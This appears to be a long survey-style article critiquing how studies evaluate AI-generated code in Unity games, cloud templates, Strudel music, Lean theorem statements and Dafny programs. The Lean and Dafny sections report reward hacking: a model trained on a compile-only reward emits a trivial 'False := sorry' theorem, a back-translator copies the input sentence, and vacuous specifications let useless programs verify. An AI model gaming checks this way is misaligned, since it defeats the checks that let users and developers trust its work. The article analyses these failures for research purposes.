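The identical 0.12 for all four models comes from the scoring rule. In three of the games (Evade, Guard and Survive), the reference has no winning steps. If the program finds none in the generated game either, the formula gives 0/0, which Mage counts as a perfect score of 1. Three perfect scores across 26 games contribute 0.115 to the average, which rounds to 0.12, so the other 276 plain-language attempts must all have scored zero.

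A winning step counts as a match only if the script's name matches too, so the uniform zero doesn't show that none of these games could be won. In the reference version of "Ownership", a script called `ChangeColor` reacts when the player touches a box, and one called `GoalManager` checks whether the count is complete. A model that wrote the same game with scripts called `Box` and `ScoreKeeper` would get no credit for either step. Nothing suggests that the plain-language prompt mentioned the reference names. Liu and Tatar attribute the 0.12 to a failure to trace the winning path rather than to the gameplay, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

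The structured descriptions, by contrast, contained the answers. They included the reference scripts with complete method bodies, and they listed the script, event, condition and effect for each winning step, which are the items the mechanism score checks for. A high score shows that the model copied these items into its file, but it is weak evidence that the game works. Only 1 of Gemma's 78 behaviour-only attempts ran, yet their mechanism score was 0.97.

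Another problem with the claim of anti-correlation is that the evidence compares averages for different prompts. The study does not report whether an individual game that compiles is more or less likely to be right, which is what a user wants to know. It could not do so within the plain-language condition, because the mechanism score there depends only on which game the model was writing. In the behaviour-only condition, the model whose code ran most often also had the highest mechanism score. DeepSeek's compile rate rose with structured descriptions, from 23% to 29% and then 42%.

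Most of the results have a simpler explanation. A structured description calls for a longer program with more references to Unity's functions, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. The compiler error for an unknown type, for instance, occurred 469 times with structured descriptions and never without them. The description also supplies the names that the scoring rewards, so it can lower the run rate and raise the score without any direct link between the two.

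### What remains of the finding

The strongest evidence that running games lack requested content comes from the full-scene condition, which the paper treats as the success. Its prompt listed every object and told the model to create all of them, so matching names is a fair test. DeepSeek's 17 running games had an F1 of 0.06 for object names and 0.33 for component types. Qwen3's 33 running games scored 0.56 on both. The descriptions left out user-interface elements, which may account for part of the shortfall, but not for the difference between the models. Many of these games must have passed the runtime check despite leaving out or changing objects the prompt specified.

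Component types also allow a fairer comparison between prompts, because they depend less on names that the author of the reference game invented. Qwen3 scored 0.32 with plain language, 0.48 with the behaviour-only description and 0.56 with the full scene. The gap is real but far smaller than the one between 0.12 and 1.00. (These averages cover different sets of games, since only games that ran have a score.)

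The drop in runtime success also holds for three of the four models, but not for DeepSeek. Anyone who chose the prompt with the highest run rate would pick the one that asks for the least specific content. Liu and Tatar say the plain-language outputs tended to be small programs, such as scenes with a single object, but they give no count.

The study did not test whether the games could be played, and Liu and Tatar acknowledge that runtime success does not show whether a person could win. For "Ownership", an automated player could touch all eight boxes and check that the game then announces a win, whatever the scripts are called. Tests like this would show how many of the 135 plain-language games that ran were playable, without needing the reference code.

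### Cloud templates that deploy

Companies that rent computing from a cloud provider often describe what they want in a configuration file, which is called infrastructure as code. The file lists resources, such as servers, databases and access rules, and the settings, or attributes, of each. When a company deploys the file, the provider creates everything it lists.

In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) test language models on DPIaC-Eval, a benchmark of 153 such tasks for Amazon's cloud. They started from about 900 existing templates and kept those they could get to deploy. An engineer then wrote a request for each. Their repair loop, IaCGen, checks a template's format, then its syntax, and then deploys it in an otherwise empty Amazon account. Each stage allows up to six rounds of feedback. The first two rounds report only which stage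 failed, and the next four give the full error message.

Repair raised Claude 3.5's deployment success rate from 30.2% on the first attempt to 95.5% within 15 iterations. For a random sample of 51 tasks, an expert also listed the resources and attributes that each template had to contain to match the request. On average across six models, 25.2% of the final templates contained everything on the list.

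The 95.5% and the 25.2% do not describe the same runs, because the first is the best model's result on all the tasks and the second is an average over six models on a third of them. The matching figures are close enough that the contrast survives:

| Model | Deploys within 15 iterations (153 tasks) | Contains all listed resources and attributes (51 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 95.5% | 25.5% |
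| Claude 3.7 | 92.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4o | 55.2% | 21.6% |
| Average of six models | 74.8% | 25.2% |

If Claude 3.5's templates for the 51 tasks deployed about as often as the rest, at least 70% of them deployed but lacked something on the list. Deployment rate also seems to be a poor guide to which model follows requests best, since these three models' deployment rates in the table differ by 40 points and their intent scores by 10. The intent scores cover only the final templates, so they cannot show whether the repair loop removed requested content or the first draft never had it.

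It is less certain how many of these templates are silent failures, because some of the missing attributes may be things the request never asked for. The engineer who wrote the requests deliberately left out implementation details, while the expert's list requires particular attributes with particular values. All the required resources were present in 58.8% of templates, and all the required attributes in 40.5%.

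Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, provides some evidence for this. The study uses 186 tasks for Terraform, another configuration language. Generated code has to pass a validity check, then a dry run that works out what Terraform would create, and then a hidden policy that encodes the intent of the request. These are the results for GPT-4o with access to documentation:

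| Condition | Fails validity check or dry run | Fails intent policy | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 46 | 9 | 131 |
| Up to three retries | 15 | 14 | 157 |
| Up to three retries, with the policy in the prompt | 10 | 3 | 173 |

Retrying increased the number of intent failures from 9 to 14. Jouini calls this failure promotion, meaning that code that used to fail an early check now gets far enough to fail a later one. Something similar happens with stronger models. Without documentation or retries, GPT-5.4 had 28 intent failures and GPT-4o had 18, because more of GPT-5.4's code passed the dry run. For each model, about 81% of the code that passed was right.

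When GPT-4o could read the policy, 11 of the 14 intent failures disappeared. Jouini infers that the hidden policies required things the request did not state, so the model had lacked information rather than ability. That is plausible, but the model may also have tailored its code to pass the test once it could read the policy, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It does show that a low intent score can partly reflect omissions in the request.

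The intent failures are also much rarer than in DPIaC-Eval. The tasks are probably easier, since Jouini's benchmark derives from one whose templates average 42 lines, compared with 155 in DPIaC-Eval.

Repair can also break parts of the code that were already right. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) followed Terraform code through up to five rounds of repair and recorded which security checks it passed after each round. The prompts asked for properties such as encryption and restricted access, so losing one means losing requested content. In 13.8% of the runs, at least one check failed after passing in an earlier round. The figure is 3.3% under a stricter count, which includes only checks that went from passing for every relevant resource to failing for every one.

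The true regression rate probably lies between the two figures. Agyekum and Santos prefer the lower one and describe most of the difference as a measurement artefact. But in their own example, a repair restructures the code and one of two encrypted storage buckets loses its encryption. A user would certainly call this a regression, yet the strict count leaves it out. Earlier studies could not have noticed either kind of regression, because they reported the best result so far, which can never go down.

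### Checking the objective part of a musical request

Nobody could write a complete list of requirements for a good piece of music. Ding (2026), in *Executable but Wrong*, checks only the part of a request that has a definite answer. The programs are in Strudel, a language for making music in a web browser, where short expressions describe repeating patterns of notes. One example asks for a loop at 120 beats per minute, with a kick drum on every quarter of the cycle and four bass notes per cycle between MIDI pitches 36 and 48. Here is a slightly simplified answer:

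```
stack(
  s("bd*4").late(1/8),
  note("c2 eb2 g2 bb2").s("sawtooth")
)
```

The program plays without an error, but `late(1/8)` delays every kick by an eighth of a cycle. (Ding's version puts the bass notes in angle brackets, which in Strudel play one note per cycle instead of four. The paper lists the bass count as correct, so its own example seems to contain a second silent failure.)

Ding's system, StruSpec, turns such a request into a contract, much like the contracts for equations in MOOSE. The contract can contain four kinds of requirement: tempo, the grid on which notes must start, pitch range and number of notes. Harmony, timbre and everything else stay open. The system then works as follows:

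1. It rejects programs that use features outside a limited, predictable part of Strudel.
2. It runs the program for a fixed number of cycles and records when each note starts, using exact fractions.
3. It marks each requirement as satisfied, violated or unknown. Missing evidence leads to "unknown", never to "satisfied".
4. For a violation, it produces a counterexample, which is a specific event that breaks the requirement. Here it would report that the first kick starts at 1/8, that the nearest allowed times are 0 and 1/4, and that the cause is `late(1/8)`.
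5. A language model proposes a repair, and the system runs the new program and checks the whole contract again.

The counterexample also lists the requirements that the program already meets. A repair that removed a problem by deleting the bass would fail the next check, whereas error-driven repair allowed this kind of shortcut in the physics simulations.

Four models wrote 4,000 programs, of which 3,241 (81.0%) compiled and 16.0% satisfied every requirement. Of the compiled programs, about 59% provably violated a requirement, 20% satisfied all of them, and the checker was inconclusive on the remaining 21%.

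Of the fully checkable programs for requests that Ding constructed, 59.1% contained a violation, compared with 99.9% for requests from music practitioners. The second figure is a poor estimate of how often the music was wrong, because the contracts for those requests also demanded exact track names. As with Mage, a program can fail a name check for reasons the user would not care about.

Models repaired more programs with counterexamples than with a general failure message, though most programs stayed broken. Of 600 failed programs, GLM-5.2 repaired 96 with counterexamples and 31 with the general message, while DeepSeek V4 Pro repaired 115 and 26. On a first set of practitioners' requests, neither kind of feedback led to any repairs, because the contracts referred to tracks that the programs were not allowed to have. Ding then collected 192 new requests and had the people who wrote them confirm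 what each track was for. On these, counterexamples led to 17 repairs with GLM and 12 with DeepSeek, compared with 0 and 1 with general messages. In 125 of the 192 cases, the initial program never reached a complete check.

It is unclear which part of the feedback helps. In a separate experiment with a single repair attempt, adding the offending event or its location in the code to the feedback made almost no difference. The benefit may come from the repeated checking, or from stating exactly which requirement failed and by how much.

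Giving the model a correct contract before it wrote the music program lowered the share of programs that satisfied all the requirements from 23.2%, with the request alone, to 18.7%. In the physics simulations, a contract had improved the first draft. One difference is that those models wrote the contract themselves, which made them work out the physics, while the music requests already stated every requirement. Ding suggests that restating the requirements in a contract only gave the model more to reconcile, but did not test this.

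A user who writes only a request also needs something to turn it into a contract, and that contract can execute without matching the request. When a language model wrote the contracts, 95.7% were executable but only 7.7% were equivalent to the correct one. A checker that enforces a wrong contract will approve the wrong music, so the authors' confirmation in the second set of requests is probably essential. Confirming a contract also doesn't take much effort, since a musician can read four lines about tempo and pitch more easily than a program.

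Even with the right contract, "satisfied" means only that a program meets the four kinds of requirement. Ding does not analyse how the repaired programs sound to listeners, so a repaired loop might have every kick in the right place and still sound bad.

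## Lean statements that compile but say something else

Before Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, can check a proof, someone has to translate the theorem from textbook English into code. Although the theorem has an exact meaning, the checker never receives the English, so it cannot compare the translation with the original. Language models now do much of this translation, which researchers call autoformalization. A wrong translation undermines everything built on it, because automated provers search for proofs of the translated statement and developers train new provers on large collections of such statements.

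### What Lean checks when the proof is missing

Most translation systems produce only the theorem statement, followed by the placeholder `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a theorem without a proof. In an invented example, the request is to state that a/b + b/a is at least 2 for any positive real numbers a and b.

```lean
-- what the request says
theorem faithful (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) :
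    a / b + b / a ≥ 2 := by sorry

-- the condition on b is missing
theorem dropped (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) :
    a / b + b / a ≥ 2 := by sorry

-- natural numbers in place of real numbers
theorem changed (a b : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) :
    a / b + b / a ≥ 2 := by sorry
```

All three compile once the file imports Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The second statement is false, since a = 1 and b = −1 give −2. The third is also false, because Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so a = 2 and b = 3 give 0 + 1 = 1. Although Lean is a proof checker, it only checks that a statement ending in `sorry` compiles.

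A serious attempt at a proof would eventually raise suspicion about these two errors, because a false statement has no proof. A statement that is too weak, however, can pass even the strictest acceptance check. For example, if the translation requires both 0 < a and a < 0, no number meets both conditions, so the theorem is trivially true and Lean accepts a very short proof of it.

Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a translation that looks almost literal. One item in *Beyond Compilation* is the claim that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. In Lean, the set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but does not contain the identity. The textbook statement is about matrix groups, whose members all have inverses,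 but the translation omits that condition. Three human reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

### Files that compile while empty or hollow

Some files have far less content than these. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, describes a system that translates theorems from research papers into Lean to find out whether they are new. During development, files passed its acceptance check in five ways without stating the theorem:

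| What the file contained | Why it passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | An empty file has no errors |
| `def CongruentNumber := True` | The definition is valid Lean, though it has no mathematical content |
| A correct definition but no theorem | The check required a definition or a theorem, and found one |
| A definition whose body is `sorry` | The definition has a name and a type |
| One direction of an "if and only if" | The half that is present is correct |

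In the first run, all five files were empty. Porto added a safeguard after each discovery, but the next kind of failure got past it. Porto concludes that human review is unavoidable because no rule about the code's form can determine what it means. That seems right for the last row, but a short program could catch most of the others by requiring a theorem and allowing `sorry` only once, at the theorem's end. *SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) requires exactly one `sorry` for this reason.

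Porto read the seven translations that had passed and found that four were faithful. One of the others, about percolation (the study of random connections), made the event trivial, so the code left nothing to prove about it. Counting placeholders would not catch this. The sample is too small to estimate a failure rate, and the four faithful translations came from papers that Porto had also used to choose the language model.

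Competition problems raise another difficulty because many of them ask a question, while a Lean theorem has to make a claim. Take the request to find all real numbers x with x² − 4 = 0. A translator that does not know the answer can state that a set of solutions exists:

```lean
theorem roots : ∃ S : Set ℝ, ∀ x : ℝ, x ∈ S ↔ x^2 - 4 = 0 := by sorry
```

If a Lean statement asks for the set S of solutions to x² − 4 = 0, a prover can define S as "the set of all x with x² − 4 = 0" without solving the equation. Hirtz and colleagues suggest asking for a list instead of a set, so that the prover has to supply the numbers 2 and −2. This works only if there are finitely many solutions.

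The translator can also guess the answer and write it into the theorem. Hirtz and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a set of 300 competition problems without their solutions. Nearly all the problems were phrased as questions. When the model wrote each theorem in one step and then repaired it, 70.9% of the theorems contained a guessed answer. In an audit of this approach's rejected drafts, 80.6% were mathematically false. Their system, SAGE, first rewrites the question as a claim and then translates the claim, which cut the share of theorems with guessed answers to 2.7%.

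### Measuring the gap on textbook statements

*Beyond Compilation* measures how often compiling statements are unfaithful. It tests eight systems on 227 statements from four free university textbooks: 97 in algebra, 63 in topology, 48 in real analysis and 19 in complex analysis. The textbooks contain no Lean code, and a theorem can have several good translations, so there is no reference answer. A translation passes only if it compiles and both LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, give it at least 9 out of 10. Gemini accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so GPT-5.2's score nearly always decides the outcome.

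Seven of the systems, two general models and five specialized in Lean, get one attempt per statement. The eighth is an agent that runs on GPT-5.2 and has up to 24 steps in which to request a draft from Herald (one of the specialized models), search for definitions, and compile its work. The last column and the compile rates of the one-attempt systems are calculated from the published counts.

| System | Compiles | Accepted | Gap (points) | Real errors (points) | Rejected share of compiling outputs |
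|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 | 23.8 | 34% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% | 21.2 | 20.3 | 63% |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7% | 6.2% | 14.5 | 14.1 | 70% |
| Herald | 21.6% | 10.1% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 53% |
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1% | 4.6% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 58% |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3% | 13.8% | 6.5 | 5.1 | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 3.1 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

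(Both Kimina models and StepFun-Formalizer were tested on 217 of the statements.)

The gap in points, which the paper emphasizes, is small for any system whose outputs rarely compile. The last column is a better guide to how strongly a successful compile indicates a faithful statement. By that measure, the agent's compiling outputs were about half as likely to be rejected as Goedel-Prover's, but twice as likely as those of GPT-5.2 without tools.

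One of the agent's errors turned a true theorem into a false one by omitting one requirement. In the textbook, a complex analytic function on a region has a logarithm exactly when it is never zero and it takes every loop in the region to a loop that can shrink to a point without touching zero. The agent's version of the second condition requires only that, for every loop in the region, some shrinkable loop exists at the corresponding point. It doesn't require this loop to be the image of the first one. A loop that stays at a single point always qualifies, so the condition is always true. The resulting theorem is false, since the function g(z) = z on the plane without zero is never zero but has no logarithm there. Both judges gave the translation 4 points, and the human reviewers gave it 5, 4 and 3.

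### How much of the gap humans confirmed

Some of the 29.5-point gap comes from the judges' mistakes. Three reviewers, who did not know the judges' scores, read all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but were rejected. The majority confirmed 54 as errors, which account for 23.8 points of the gap, and considered the other 13 faithful. A single expert also checked 70 accepted translations and found 67 faithful. Together, these audits imply that about 30% of the agent's compiling translations are unfaithful, slightly less than the 34% that the judges rejected.

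A further audit used another system, Aristotle, on 60 randomly chosen statements. The automatic criterion agreed with the human majority in 54 of the 59 usable cases. LeanScorer, an existing automatic method that also relies on a language model, agreed with it in 45.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap. Of its agent's translations of 400 statements, 89.5% compiled and 60.5% were accepted by the judges. The study could not have separated real errors from judge errors, because its expert checked only accepted translations and could see the judges' scores.

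The human labels are uncertain too. Of the agent's rejected translations, one reviewer considered 22 of 67 faithful and another only 8 of 62. Two of the three reviewers co-wrote the paper. Later checks in Lean showed that the human majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations across the audits, including one that was false because it left out the condition a ≤ b.

Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, classified the other seven systems' 145 rejections, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked each classification. No human reviewed them. On 69 rejections that humans had already labelled, this review found 47 of the 57 errors. It also flagged 4 of the 12 translations that the humans considered faithful, but Lean confirmed that two of those four were real errors. The review classified 132 of the 145 rejections as translation errors. Many were as empty as Porto's examples, such as theorems whose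 statement is just `True` or that have impossible conditions, so the high totals for the specialized models are probably about right.

### What Lean feedback adds

The agent's statements compile far more often than those GPT-5.2 writes alone, and *Beyond Compilation* tests which tools are responsible. The researchers ran all 227 statements with every combination of three tools: Herald's drafts, search, and Lean feedback, which lets the agent compile its work and read the error messages. Five of the eight combinations appear here.

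| Tools | Compiles | Accepted | Accepted share of compiling outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 45 | 83% |
| Search | 109 | 80 | 73% |
| Lean feedback | 203 | 127 | 63% |
| Lean feedback and search | 189 | 132 | 70% |
| All three | 198 | 131 | 66% |

Averaged over the settings of the other two tools, Lean feedback raised the compile rate by 49.3 percentage points. Translations that the judge accepted as faithful account for 27.2 of those points, and translations it rejected account for the other 22.1, nearly half of the gain. Some of these rejections are errors, but if about four fifths are correct, as in the human audit of the full agent, a little over a third of the gain comes from unfaithful statements. Lean feedback still improved faithfulness far more than either of the other tools did.

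Deletion during repair does not seem to be the main cause, since adding feedback alone turned 90 unaccepted statements into accepted ones and lost only 8 previously accepted ones. More likely, the statements GPT-5.2 could not get to compile at first were harder, and it often misstated them once they compiled. This matches the earlier calculation about retrying, in which tasks still unsolved after several failures are the most likely to end in a false positive.

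The agent's stopping rule probably makes this worse. A run ends as soon as a statement first compiles, so the agent cannot go back and compare that statement with the textbook. The prompt includes an instruction to check the meaning as well, but the program does not enforce it.

The number of steps in a run gives some indication of whether its translation will be accepted. Among runs with Lean feedback, 82.9% of those that took one or two steps ended in an accepted translation, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 or more, a group that includes runs that never compiled. A developer could send the results of long runs to a human reviewer first.

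Adding search to Lean feedback reduced the number of compiling statements by 14. Among those that compiled, the number accepted rose by 5, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance, while the number rejected fell by 19. The main benefit was that some silent failures became visible as compile errors, but a ranking by compile rate would count that against the tool.

At least one of the eight combinations produced an accepted translation for 175 of the statements, compared with 131 for the full agent. The full agent's output compiled for 34 of the 44 statements it missed, so a compiler check could not have shown that they needed a better translation.

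### When most of the errors are the judge's

The results look very different for newer models. The researchers gave the same task to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt per statement and no tools. The only judge was GPT-5.2, which was released before both models.

| Model | Compiles | Accepted | Rejected after compiling | Rejections that were translation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
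| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 83.3% | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.0% | 83.3% | 29 | 3 |

The two-stage review found translation errors in 4 of the 54 rejections. It attributed 32 to the judge, 11 to textbook statements that were false, incomplete or ambiguous, and 7 to both the judge and the textbook. Most of the measured gap for these two models therefore came from the judge. Treating every rejection as a wrong statement would overestimate the share of statements that compiled but were wrong, putting it at more than a tenth.

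GPT-5.2 often rejected correct translations because they used an unusual but equivalent form. In one case, it claimed that a product of two swaps was the inverse of a permutation, but Lean confirmed that the product was the permutation itself. It also gave the two models different grades for essentially the same statement. One pair of statements was identical character for character, but one received 10 points and the other received 2.

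The same judge was much more reliable about the older systems, and this does not require it to have become worse. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful ones that the judge wrongly rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it wrongly accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose a system produces 200 compiling translations, and the judge rejects 10% of the faithful ones and accepts 10% of the unfaithful ones. If 60 are unfaithful, the judge rejects 54 of them and 14 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 2 are unfaithful, it rejects an average of 1.8 of them and 19.8 faithful ones, so 8% of its rejections are correct. As translators improve, a smaller share of the same judge's rejections are correct, so it becomes less useful for finding errors.

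The count of four should be treated with caution because Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the first stage of the review and so assessed its own translations. The review also missed about one error in six when the researchers tested it against human labels, though correcting for that would raise the total only to about five. Stronger support comes from the part of the result that does not depend on any reviewer. In 10 pairs, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's statement and rejected the other's nearly identical one, and Lean proved the two statements equivalent in 9 of those pairs. These proofs show that the grades are inconsistent, but not that either statement in a pair matches the textbook.

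Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the models' total error rate is also unknown. All four textbooks are public on GitHub, so both models may have seen them during training. For these models and well-known undergraduate material, a successful compile now seems fairly good evidence of a faithful statement. Whether that holds for new research mathematics is an open question, and it did not hold for the agent, a strong system built on GPT-5.2.

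Simple fixes to the judging did not help much. When GPT-5.2 graded the rejected translations five more times, 37 of the 50 that were not translation errors stayed rejected, while two of the four real errors were accepted in a majority of the new grades. Of the 32 translations that the judge had misjudged, giving it the relevant Mathlib definitions raised the number accepted from 10 to 11.

Some disagreements can't be settled without deciding whether a faithful translation of a false statement should correct it. Three of the textbook statements were false as printed because they lacked a condition. Opus added the condition and GPT-5.2 rejected the result, while Astra translated the statements literally and got 10 points each time. On a fourth false statement, GPT-5.2 accepted the corrected version and rejected the literal one. A user who wants a usable theorem would prefer the correction,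 while one checking the textbook would need the literal translation.

### Putting a judge inside the repair loop

SAGE, the system with the one-`sorry` rule, addresses the weak stopping rule. After each attempt, a language model compares the Lean statement with the problem and looks for missing, wrong and extra components. SAGE keeps trying until the statement compiles and passes this comparison, or until it runs out of rounds. Hirtz and colleagues tested the results with a separate judge, which had to approve a statement four times out of four. The results below are for the 300 competition problems when SAGE also received a written solution. Both of the last two columns require the statement to compile.

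| Feedback | Compiles | Passes the outside judge | Passes SAGE's own gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 52.7% | 54.7% |
| Compiler errors | 95.0% | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Compiler errors and the gate | 96.0% | 77.3% | 93.7% |

Once the loop used the gate as its target, the gate's pass rate rose by 19 points, while the outside judge's rose by 2.3. A version of the system that writes each statement in one step shows the same pattern, with rises of 23 and 2 points. The gate's 93.7% pass rate is therefore not a usable estimate of how many statements are faithful. The outside judge may be too strict, but that alone would not explain why its pass rate barely rose.

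The gate helped more when the system had no solution to work from, raising the pass rate under the outside judge from 42.7% with compiler feedback alone to 50.3%. The true benefit may be larger, because SAGE avoids guessing by writing statements that say only that an answer exists, and the outside judge tends to reject these.

The table also offers little support for the paper's argument that repairing compiler errors tends to drop or trivialize conditions. About 78% of the compiling statements passed the outside judge before compiler feedback and 79% after it, whereas the share fell sharply in *Beyond Compilation*. One possible reason is that a written solution helps the model get the meaning right, which would leave mostly mechanical errors for the compiler to find.

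The gate's accuracy depends on how difficult the examples are. It agreed with three Lean annotators on 71.1% of 45 drafts, which were selected to include many subtle errors. It was 85.7% accurate on a public collection of 859 labelled translations and 88.8% accurate on another of 3,752. The 71.1% figure may better reflect its accuracy in a repair loop, where the obvious errors disappear early and the remaining ones are hard to notice.

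Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced the smaller of the two collections in *ReForm* and found that the best language models judged 85.8% of the items in it correctly. They also found semantic errors in the human-written Lean statements of two standard benchmarks, affecting 16.4% of those in miniF2F (competition problems) and 38.5% of those in ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics). Comparing a statement with a human translation would therefore not be a safe replacement for an LLM judge.

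### Rewarding one check at a time

The same two checks, compilation and a judge's verdict, can also serve as a training reward. Huang, Jin and colleagues (*FormaRL*, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models to translate theorems. A translation received a reward of 1 if it compiled and another language model judged it consistent with the original, and 0 otherwise. To see whether both conditions were necessary, they also trained models with only one condition and tested them on ProofNet.

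| Reward | Compiles | Judged consistent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Consistency only | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0% |

The model rewarded for compilation learned to write the same simple, irrelevant statement for every problem. In the paper's example, the problem is to prove that a complex differentiable function is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The model answered:

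```lean
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

This theorem states a contradiction, and Lean accepts it because of the placeholder. The output ignores the problem every time, which misreading can't explain, so this is an exploit rather than an omission. The model rewarded for consistency learned to copy sentences from the problem into its answer. The judge approved about three quarters of these answers, but almost none were valid Lean.

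A small Qwen coding model trained with both checks in the reward wrote Lean statements that compiled for 35.6% of the ProofNet problems and passed both checks for 26.2%. Its training had included the English versions of these problems. On problems from textbooks outside the training set, its statements passed both checks 9.6% of the time, up from 2.4% before training.

Passing both checks is still only a proxy for faithfulness. The paper prints a typical output of the combined reward for the same problem about constant functions, and it is not faithful either. Shortened, its two conditions are:

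```lean
(h_f_holomorphic : ∀ z : ℂ, ∀ U : Set ℂ, IsOpen U ∧ ...)
(h_im_constant : ∀ z w : ℂ, f z = f w → Im (f z) = Im (f w))
```

The first condition requires every set of complex numbers to be open. That is false, so no function can satisfy the condition, and the theorem is vacuously true. The second requires only that equal numbers have equal imaginary parts, which is true of any function and doesn't make the imaginary part constant. Training with both checks eliminated the crude exploits, but the model could still produce a statement that resembles the problem without capturing any of its content.

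Huang and colleagues looked for reward hacking by reading 100 translations from their trained model and 100 from an existing one. Of the translations that compiled, they accepted 38.8% from their own model and 25.0% from the existing one, while the LLM judge accepted 50.4% and 37.4%. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 points too high for both models, so there is no sign that training taught the model to exploit this judge in particular. But the published success rates depend on the same judge, so they are probably too high for both models.

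A lenient judge is more likely to accept a wrong translation when it selects among many candidates. The judge that Huang and colleagues used for evaluation, a small Qwen model, rejected 79.7% of deliberately wrong translations of ProofNet problems. If its decisions were independent, it would have only about a 16% chance (0.797⁸) of rejecting eight wrong candidates in a row. The researchers therefore let the compiler choose the candidate and used the judge only to grade it.

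Back-translation is another way to reward meaning, and it is a form of semantic reconstruction. Shebzukhov (2026), in *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning*, trained one model to translate English into Lean and a second to translate Lean back into English. The second model then stayed fixed while the first continued to learn. For each statement s, the reward was

cos(e(s), e(g(f(s)))),

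where f translates into Lean, g translates back, and e turns a sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, as they do for identical sentences. This measure is known as cycle consistency.

Training raised the average score from 0.513 to 0.669 on unseen statements from the main dataset, and from 0.422 to 0.561 on problems from the Putnam competition. But when the supposed Lean code closely resembled English, the back-translator sometimes repeated the original sentence word for word, which earned a perfect reward however bad the code was. Shebzukhov calls this reward hacking but does not report how often it happened, and trusts the Putnam result more because the main dataset may contain repetitive patterns. The same back-translator produced both the reward and the test scores, so the scores cannot show how much of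 the improvement is real.

The reward did not include a compile check, and Shebzukhov names adding one as the most useful next step. FormaRL's results suggest that a compile check would stop a model from submitting plain English. But the compiler ignores comments, so a model could still write a trivial theorem and put the original sentence above it in a comment. FormaRL removes comments before its judge reads the code, and they would also need to be removed before a back-translator reads it.

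## Programs proved correct against specifications that say too little

Unlike most of the Lean theorems in the previous section, a formally verified program comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification for every input. But if the specification is weak, a model can produce a valid proof for a program that is useless to the person who asked for it.

### What Dafny proves about a program

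Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer specifies a method (a procedure) by writing a precondition after the keyword `requires`, which limits the inputs the method must handle, and a postcondition after `ensures`, which the output must satisfy. Dafny turns the code and this specification into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, the kind of tool ORSMT used to compare optimization models. If the solver proves the formulas, then for every input that meets the precondition, the method finishes and its output meets the postcondition.

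Suppose a user asks for a method that sorts a list of integers, and the specification requires only that the output is ordered:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

Dafny accepts this program, which always returns an empty list. An empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, so the proof is valid for every input. Requiring the output to be as long as the input would not help much, because the method could return a list of zeros. Adding this line closes the hole:

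```dafny
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records which elements a list contains and how often, so the output now has to be a permutation of the input. For a list of integers, the sorted list is the only output that meets both conditions.

An overly restrictive precondition can also make a specification too weak. With `requires |a| == 0`, the program above satisfies even the stronger postcondition, because it only has to sort empty lists. With `requires false`, no input qualifies, so the specification is vacuous and every program verifies.

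Serious systems have had gaps like this. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) gives the example of IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. Its code carried out each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. When reviewers disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, the program still verified.

### Training a model against the verifier

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) used the Dafny verifier's result as a training reward. The tasks were originally ordinary programming exercises and came from the collection in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025). Each prompt contained an English description, a Dafny specification and an empty method to fill in. Tan used 618 tasks for training and 265 for testing.

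A small Qwen model wrote eight answers to each training task. An answer scored 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also scored 0 if it changed the specification or used a command that makes Dafny skip the proof.

The average reward on the test tasks rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581, and ended at 0.539. Tan reports these figures as percentages, but they are not pass rates because they include the partial credit. The best verification rate was between 53.4%, if every program that failed to verify still compiled, and 58.1%, if none of them did.

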